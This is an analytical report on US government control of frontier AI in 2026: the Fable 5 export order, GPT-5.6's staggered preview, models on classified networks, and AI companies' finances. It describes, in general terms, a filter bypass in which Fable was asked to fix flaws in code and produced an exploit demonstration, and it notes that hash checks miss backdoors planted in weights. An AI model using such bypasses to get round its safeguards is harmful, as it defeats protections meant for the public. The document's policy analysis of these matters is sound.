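Three days later Trump issued a memorandum on the government's own use of AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It directs military and intelligence agencies to buy the most advanced commercial models quickly, so that their staff no longer have weaker AI than the public. This is almost the reverse of the plans in which the government keeps the strongest model and the public gets a lesser one. The memorandum also directs agencies to help willing companies protect their models against distillation and other threats, for instance by vetting staff and improving data-centre security. It calls for a classified annex within 90 days, so the published text may not be the whole policy.

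Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, before the voluntary framework existed. The two models share the same weights, but Fable has stricter filters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government helped test those filters in the weeks before the launch.

### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026).

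Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The government had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the June 2026 order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

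The letter applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco reads a controlled chip design, for example, her employer has exported the design to India. The rule does not apply to releases to U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

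Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using the service. An email address, a payment card and an approximate location don't reveal citizenship, so a French student in Boston looks much like her American roommate. Users of business accounts are even harder to check, because one customer's software may send requests on behalf of thousands of employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might also have to control automated tools that passed work to the models.

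Even a good identity check would have left a legal risk. If 10 million foreign nationals tried to use Fable and the check stopped 99.9% of them, 10,000 would still get through, and each could be a violation. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running. The letter also covered the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein notes that this could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

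On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. A source told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that more than 100 companies and institutions qualified. Anthropic no longer had to establish each user's nationality, only which organisation the user worked for. This is practical for 100 organisations but not for a consumer service.

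The restrictions on Fable remained until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, thinks that the order had a plausible legal basis but that a lot depends on whether the government was controlling the weights, the model's outputs or access to the running model.

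Export law applies most easily to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers and any copies abroad, but most of the public service could have continued.

Some outputs, such as working code for a cyberattack, might also qualify, because the export rules cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items. But the letter did not identify any such item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Most ordinary answers would not qualify. Rozenshtein suggests that the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

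Lutnick's letter restricted access itself, which is the hardest kind of restriction to defend. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies have relied on for years. Under those opinions, letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

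Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a related objection. BIS explained in 2016 that technology counts as released only once it has been revealed to someone, and that potential access is not enough. Someone who chats with Fable doesn't see its weights or source code.

The government could reply that access amounts to release because of distillation, which Anthropic had spent months warning about. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-run form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. I find this convincing for ordinary users, whose questions reveal very little about the model. It is weaker for a company running thousands of fake accounts, but a rule against such companies would not need to exclude every foreigner.

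The order also applied to people far outside the group that officials feared. One of the regulations it relied on concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, and Lutnick wrote that officials feared such users in China, Russia and elsewhere, according to the Miami Herald. But the licence requirement applied to Canadians too. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for a court to decide the case and left the Commerce Department able to make the same claim about another model.

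### The dispute over the bypass

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's filters. According to a Wall Street Journal report described by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the flaw made a "cyber weapon" usable.

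Amazon's involvement gives the complaint some weight, because an investor in Anthropic had reasons not to exaggerate, although Amazon is also a competitor.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. It said the method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that the model identified some software vulnerabilities in response. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

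If those results are right, the order did little to keep this ability from China, where Moonshot had already built a model that could do the same. But Anthropic ran the tests, and the government's letter gave no technical details for outsiders to compare them with. The results also don't show how far a skilled attacker could have extended the method. Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, so the officials' general worry was reasonable even if this example was weak.

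According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter and did not have to. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency that justified shutting down the product, unless the researchers made it only after the order.

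Four members of Congress had already written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the evidence. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), their letter, also asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding requests more often. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick wrote in his final letter that the company had promised to address security risks and work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models.

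### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI accepted a restriction before launch. On 26 June it gave a small group of customers access to GPT-5.6, a series made up of the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The government had requested the limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI submitted customers' names and officials gave feedback. About 20 partners got access at first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The public launch followed on 9 July.

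| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Licence requirement backed by penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before public launch |
| Users during the restriction | None at first, then more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 partners at first |
| Public access | Fable restored on 1 July | Began on 9 July |
| Delay for the public | About 19 days | 13 days |

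OpenAI called its decision voluntary, but made it two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the voluntary process. A company could reasonably take this as a threat.

The preview held back both the strongest model and Terra, which OpenAI described as about as good as GPT-5.5 at half the price. OpenAI already sold GPT-5.5, so delaying Terra made customers wait for a cheaper product without keeping much new ability from attackers.

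Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", TechCentral reported. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, made a similar complaint about Mythos 5 because outsiders didn't know how officials had chosen the approved companies. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Officials have a sensible reason to give power companies and banks a cybersecurity tool before everyone else. But without published criteria or an appeal process, a company left off the list can't tell whether officials had a security reason or favoured a competitor.

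Delay also helps foreign competitors. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that China would have more time to catch up if American companies couldn't release new models widely. If closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones, the 19 days that Fable was offline were equal to roughly 16% of that lead. Foreign customers may also turn to other suppliers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the episode strengthened the case for allies to build their own models, because it showed that they could lose access to an American one overnight.

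The two cases suggest that a mass-market service can survive only under access rules it can apply at that scale. A company can vet 20 or 100 organisations individually, but a sudden rule based on citizenship closed a service whose weights had stayed private. With six months' notice, Anthropic might have built an identity check and lost only some of its customers rather than all of them. If officials let the public keep receiving answers, classifying the weights might affect customers less than the June order did, but it would affect staff and host companies much more. The order was therefore a poor test of classification.

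Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also unusually bad. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. A company on better terms with the administration might have settled the matter in a weekend. No one knows whether the restriction prevented an attack, or how many customers would have left if it had lasted a year.

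The government could reverse course easily only because the weights were still on servers Anthropic controlled. Forrest (2026) notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that action after a release may fail for open models.

### Secret rules for models on public sale

When Fable returned, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and provide computing power for government tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposed ratings are based on how much ability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on added ability,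 if Anthropic's tests are right. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials met those companies and others, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies. The next day Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers were criticising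 the administration's "ad-hoc" approach, while technology companies were offering ideas to protect their federal contracts.

It is unclear how firmly anyone is committed. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but a week later Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that no participant had publicly described a final agreement.

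There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, since detailed hacking benchmarks could help an attacker measure and improve their own model. Semafor's *View* adds that the framework's practical value is the head start it gives the government on new attacks and defences, which it would want to keep private anyway. But neither is a reason to withhold the general criteria, the deadlines or how a company can challenge a decision. RUSI points to the European Union, whose AI Office can demand access to a model under a published law.

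The framework reportedly covers only closed models. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP story, says the government probably exempted open-weight models to help American developers compete with China. The exemption may be good industrial policy, but it leaves out the models that, unlike closed ones, can't be withdrawn after a mistake.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework by September. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right was asking for its publication, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's renamed testing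 centre to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent. If its staff answer to political officials, a company whose model fails a classified test will find it even harder to know whether the reason was technical.

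## Commercial models inside classified government networks

US agencies already use unclassified frontier models for secret work. A company trains a model for the general market and copies the weights onto a network that only cleared people can use. In the notation f(x; w), the text x that an analyst types is classified, and the answer usually is too. The weights w are the same as in the public version, or nearly the same, and they remain unclassified. This is roughly the reverse of the proposals to train every frontier model in secret.

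The arrangement works because running the model does not change its weights. The chips hold the analyst's text in memory while they compute an answer, but once the system erases that text, no trace of it remains in the model. The secrets are in the files, the requests and the answers, which agencies have protected on isolated networks for decades.

### The delivery of o3 to Los Alamos

The best-documented case is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, with Microsoft's help. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised a "careful and selective review" of the nuclear uses and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other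 two nuclear weapons laboratories, would share the machine.

According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases accompanied by armed security. Researchers first used the model for many kinds of science. In August, the laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a secure network so that they could use it for weapons research.

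Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) also reports that o3 was running on a classified network by 28 August, on a machine with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Its account doesn't describe the delivery, so the detail about the briefcases relies on Vox's reporting.

OpenAI was already selling the model to the public, but armed guards still helped protect the trade secret in its weights. They also protected the laboratory, because someone who altered the weights on the way could have planted a backdoor in a model that weapons scientists would rely on. A recipient can detect such a change by computing a hash, a short number derived from the whole file, and comparing it with the sender's. But a matching hash shows only that the file didn't change in transit, so it wouldn't have revealed a backdoor that a spy had planted at OpenAI before the model left for Los Alamos.

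The scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Vox he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". The move to the secure network cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. Partly for that reason, the laboratory planned two new supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

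### Secret clouds and Impact Levels 6 and 7

Most agencies don't own a machine like Venado, so they rent computing capacity. Microsoft and Amazon run separate data centres for secret and top-secret work, and Google sells an isolated version of its cloud for such work. These services use much of the same software as the companies' public clouds, but they have no connection to the public internet, and cleared staff run them. A model developer can therefore reach classified users without building a secure data centre. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this through a 2024 deal with Amazon and the software company Palantir.

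The Pentagon rates cloud services by Impact Level, a scale based on how sensitive the data are. Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover unclassified information, and Level 6 covers secret information. Breaking Defense (2026) calls Level 7 a semi-official term. People commonly use it for networks above secret, but DW describes Levels 6 and 7 as going no higher than secret, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon's latest approvals extend above that level.

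In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI products on Level 6 and 7 networks. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined the same day. The stated purposes include combining data from many sources. Executive Gov's *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* also lists supporting decisions in complex operations. Some companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details.

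An Impact Level determines what data a network may hold, but it doesn't make the software on that network secret. For example, if the startup Reflection installs one of its open-weight models on a Level 6 network, anyone can still download the same weights, while the military's questions to the model stay secret.

### Who maintains the model

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, on 27 February 2026. The terms OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allow "all lawful purposes" but leave much of the technical control with the company. The model runs only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI runs and updates the filters around it and won't supply a version without safeguards. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with government staff, and cleared safety researchers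 help oversee the system. Intelligence agencies within the department, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

These terms make OpenAI responsible for the safeguards, but they don't specify who installs new weights or how updates reach a network with no internet connection. If someone finds a way around the filters, OpenAI can change its public service within hours. On an isolated network, somebody has to carry the new filter across the boundary and check it for malicious code. OpenAI's main safety team can't read the classified conversations to look for misuse, so the few employees with clearances have to do that work, and they can't discuss what they find with most of their colleagues.

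OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. But an isolated copy of a model would keep running until somebody removed it, because the supplier can't shut it down remotely. The supplier would have to rely on the law, the contract and its control over updates. An agency that kept an old model against the supplier's wishes would get no new versions and no help from the supplier's engineers when something went wrong.

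Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how valuable this support is. In February 2026, Anthropic was the only large AI developer whose model was available on the military's classified networks, according to a Reuters report carried by bzh.life in *Пентагон веде переговори із розробниками ШІ для використання нейромереж у засекречених системах*. Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* that Anthropic then rejected the Pentagon's "best and final offer" over concerns about domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

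*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration that was still unfinished in September, more than six months after the president ordered the removal of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could refuse terms, but it couldn't stop the government from switching to other suppliers. With eight approved companies, the Pentagon is less exposed to one supplier's refusal, but it also has more systems to test and protect.

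### Training a company's model on secrets

A model that can read classified files but was not trained on them may fail to interpret an agency's abbreviations or recognise the sensor data that a military analyst sees every day. By March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing whether companies could train military versions of their models on classified data.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of a company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

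Vincent reported that by September the Pentagon had begun deploying frontier models tuned for military use, but such tuning doesn't require classified data. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) is more ambitious. It seeks support to build "frontier-class AI models" from the laboratory's experimental data, including results from weapons tests.

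The weights that come out of such training would probably have to be classified. The ownership test in Executive Order 13526, which protects a company's ordinary weights from classification, would no longer be much of an obstacle, because the company would be producing the new version for the government. Derivative classification would apply more naturally too. Training changes the weights from w to

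w′ = w + Δ,

where Δ is the change caused by the classified data. If the data are secret and someone can recover part of them from w′, then w′ contains secret information in a new form. For a model trained on nuclear weapons data, the Atomic Energy Act could apply as well.

Even if a model retains only a small part of its training data and most of Δ is harmless, an agency would struggle to show which part is. If it trained on a million documents and an attacker had just a 0.1% chance of recovering any given one, about 1,000 documents would be recoverable. Testers can prove that a particular secret can be extracted, but they can't prove that the rest never will be, because they can't try every possible request. Nor can the agency black out the sensitive numbers as it would lines in a report, because nobody knows which numbers those are. A cautious official would have to mark the whole file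 at the level of the most highly classified document used in training.

The agency could keep Δ in a separate file instead. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, engineers leave w unchanged and train a small add-on for each layer. If a layer has 10,000 × 10,000 numbers, or 100 million, the add-on might be two tables of 10,000 × 16 numbers, 320,000 in all. Only the add-on would need a classification marking in storage, but the combined model would need one while it ran.

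An add-on 0.32% the size of a one-terabyte model would be about 3.2 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. That makes it much easier to steal than the full weights, and anyone who also had the commercial model could use it. Small add-ons are also probably better at teaching a model a style or a narrow skill than a large body of new facts.

With either method, the classified training fits only the version of w that the engineers started from. When the company releases a better model, the engineers have to repeat the training and the security checks, or keep using the old one. The company can't use the version trained on classified data in its public products. The agency can't give that version to a rival supplier, because most of the numbers in it still belong to the company.

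### Need-to-know after training

Under the need-to-know rule, an analyst who studies Iraq may not read reports from agents in China, even if both sets of documents have the same classification marking. Agencies enforce this rule by dividing their files into compartments, so that one careless or disloyal employee can reveal only a fraction of them.

A model trained on everything has no such divisions, because every request passes through all the weights and no part of the file is set aside for China or Iraq. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company, Unstructured, prepares documents for AI systems, told German that with such a model "compartmentalization goes out the window". The Iraq analyst could ask for the real names of agents in Asia and might get them.

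An agency could train the model to refuse questions outside a user's job, but refusals can fail, and here the person trying to get around them might be a foreign spy with a valid clearance.

Separate models would be safer, but the number needed could grow quickly. With n compartments, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of access, so ten compartments give 1,024, including access to none. Staff would actually hold far fewer of these combinations, but each one in use would need its own trained model, and the agency would have to retrain them all whenever it adopted a new base model.

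Retrieval avoids the problem by keeping secrets out of the weights. When the analyst asks a question, ordinary software searches only the documents she is allowed to see, copies the relevant passages into the input x, and passes them to an unchanged commercial model. With ten compartments, the agency needs ten document libraries but only one model. If the analyst moves to another job, an administrator changes her permissions without retraining the model.

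Los Alamos has a system of this kind, called Terrier, on its classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that researchers can search more than two million documents with it, and that checking users' clearance and need-to-know was one of the harder parts of the work. A manager estimated that cataloguing eight decades of weapons documents by hand would have taken about 2,000 years. Language models now do much of that cataloguing by summarising the documents and picking out keywords.

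Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right passages, and a model can't spot a pattern spread over a million reports if it sees 20 of them at a time. These limits are the main argument for training on the data. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the choice a "Catch-22", because giving a model enough information to do its job means giving it too much. For most office work, though, a few relevant documents are enough. Training seems easier to justify for a narrow model with a small group of users who all have the same access, such as one that interprets a particular type of radar image.

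### How many people use it, how old the models are and what isolation costs

The military's largest AI service is GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work. It had almost 1.7 million users in July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). There is no known count of users on the classified networks.

| | Venado | Level 6 and 7 networks | GenAI.mil |
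|---|---|---|---|
| Information it handles | Nuclear weapons research | Secret, and possibly higher | Unclassified |
| Hardware | The laboratory's own supercomputer | Mainly classified clouds | Secure servers for unclassified work |
| Models | OpenAI's o3 in August 2025 | Products from eight approved companies | Gemini, with ChatGPT and Grok added in August 2026 |
| Users | Scientists at three laboratories | Not published | Almost 1.7 million |

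The department has about 3 million personnel, which sets a rough upper limit on the number of people using the military networks. Even if all of them had access, they would equal only 0.6% of the users of a public service with 500 million. If each person received 2,000 tokens a day, the department would need 6 billion tokens a day, or about 69,000 a second. If each replica produced 20,000 tokens a second, 11 replicas could handle three times the average load, compared with about 1,700 for the public service. If each person in the department used ten times as much text, it would need about 105 replicas. Guards can protect a few buildings holding that many replicas much more easily than a worldwide commercial fleet.

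The delay in getting a model onto these networks varies widely. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and the weights reached Los Alamos about a month later. By the time the laboratory announced that o3 was working on the classified network its weapons scientists use, OpenAI had launched its next-generation model, GPT-5.

Approval can take longer even when nothing is secret. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, and in June it planned a July launch. The Pentagon added it on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Grok arrived the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

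A six-month wait for a product doesn't necessarily mean its model is six months old, since OpenAI could install a newer version just before launch. But if an agency froze a model for six months of testing, that model might be worse than a free open-weight one, because open-weight models are about four months behind the leading models.

The president's memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to close this gap. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is trying AI agents on the paperwork for security approvals, and that its AI chief hopes to take GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. Faster paperwork shortens only part of the delay, because someone still has to test the model and move it onto the classified network.

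No reliable public figure exists for how much isolation adds to the cost. The founder of Ask Sage, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, told German that the market for making AI usable on sensitive government data was "probably" worth $2 billion. He was describing his own industry, and the figure covers more than isolation.

A supercomputer at Los Alamos can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and lasts three to five years. If a machine cost $200 million, lasted four years and served 15,000 people, it would cost about $3,300 per person a year, not counting electricity and staff. A weapons laboratory can justify that, especially since the machine also runs its simulations, but few consumers would pay that much for a chatbot.

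Isolation also leaves chips idle, because a busy secret network can't use idle machines on a top-secret one. Isolation would leave chips idle at a secret training site too.

These costs look manageable for a few million cleared users at most. The Los Alamos case shows that a laboratory can run a commercial frontier model on a closed network without OpenAI giving up its public business. OpenAI could serve both the laboratory and the public because the government never asked it to keep o3 secret. The guards at Los Alamos didn't protect the commercial copies, which a foreign spy could still have tried to steal. A version trained on classified data could stay secret, since no commercial server would hold it, but the company couldn't sell that version to the public.

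## Who pays for training if the model cannot be sold

Government contracts brought in under 2% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which summarises the prospectus for the company's November 2026 stock market listing. Most of the rest came from customers who could not use a classified model. If the government stopped those sales, somebody else would have to pay for the next model, and AI companies have already ordered much of the computing power for it.

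### Sales, investors and cloud companies

AI companies pay for training with money from customers and from investors who expect many more customers later. Until recently, Anthropic relied mostly on investors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the company had revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion in 2024. Sales have since caught up with costs. Computing costs were 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

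OpenAI has not listed its shares, so less is known about its finances. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. For 2026, the only reports come from unnamed sources. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites an October Reuters story that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue (usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had already put a similar figure near $70 billion in September, so at least one of the reports is wrong or they measure different things.

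| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Loss of $20.92 billion | Audited, but leaked |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion annualised | Not public | Unaudited, from unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Loss of $8.06 billion | Audited |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Loss of $693 million | Interim |
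| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Loss of $567 million | Interim |

US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but companies normally publish interim figures unaudited.

Anthropic's net losses were far larger, at $42 billion in 2025 and $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because of accounting rules rather than spending. Investors had lent the company money through convertible notes, which they can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss under those rules.

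Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the listing on 19 November then raised about $79.4 billion, and a private share sale alongside it raised another $26 billion.

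Some of the investors are also suppliers. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and also host and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so part of what they invest comes back to them as payment for computing. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. A ban on public sales would end these partners' sales commissions and reduce the value of their shares, just as the AI company was asking them for more money.

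### Training runs, research and inference

The final training run, which produces the weights a company releases, is a small part of the cost of developing frontier models. Researchers first run many experiments to choose the model's design and data, and some large runs fail. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to inference. Only a minority of the $5 billion paid for the final runs of models that OpenAI released. If a government paid only for the final run, the company would still have to cover most of the cost.

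Anthropic doesn't publish the cost of its final training runs. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million and that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

A ban on sales would save a company the cost of inference, but the company would lose much more in revenue. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for inference, partners' fees and marketing. On revenue of $16.29 billion, that left about $10.8 billion for research, staff and everything else. If Anthropic had sold half as much, it would have had about $5.4 billion less, a loss equal to roughly nine-tenths of what it spent on computing for training, research and internal use.

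### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its September draft prospectus had listed $518 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year.

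Anthropic can leave some of its contracts early, including its deal with SpaceX, which it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. But it must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion over the life of their contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of its customers pay for what they use and can stop at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) warns that slower demand would put pressure on its margins. Slower growth could also lead to defaults under the company's financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

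The company could survive a short ban. Its June balance plus the proceeds of the November share sales comes to about $237 billion, ignoring any change in between. That would cover the five largest deals for a little over two years at their eventual cost, though not the company's other expenses. The company could also still sell its older models. The greater danger is that lenders and suppliers would refuse to finance the next group of data centres if they expected the ban to continue.

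Anthropic's prospectus warns that restrictions like those of June 2026 could return and that the dispute with the Pentagon could cost the company revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, though the company has asked for a rehearing. The lost government contracts matter much less to Anthropic's finances than the chance that businesses will hesitate to rely on a model that officials can remove overnight.

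### How investors reacted to the June restrictions

The first reactions were pessimistic. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the limits on Anthropic and OpenAI "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. He expected "re-rating pressure", meaning investors would pay less for an AI company if officials could delay its most valuable products. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that "heck yeah there's regulatory risk" in betting on such companies.

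Others objected more to the uncertainty than to the rules themselves. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". An investor can estimate the cost of a fixed 60-day delay more easily than the cost of a letter that may arrive at any time.

Five months later Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing on record. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the company ended its first day worth about $1.27 trillion, counting only shares already issued. That is nearly 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The June restrictions evidently didn't cut the company off from capital.

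Investors bought their shares after the restrictions had ended, when the company was free to sell its models, so the purchase doesn't show that they would tolerate a classified model. Prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value during October and November, but The Paypers links this to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares. A price of 19 times revenue makes sense only if sales keep growing quickly, which a lasting ban would prevent.

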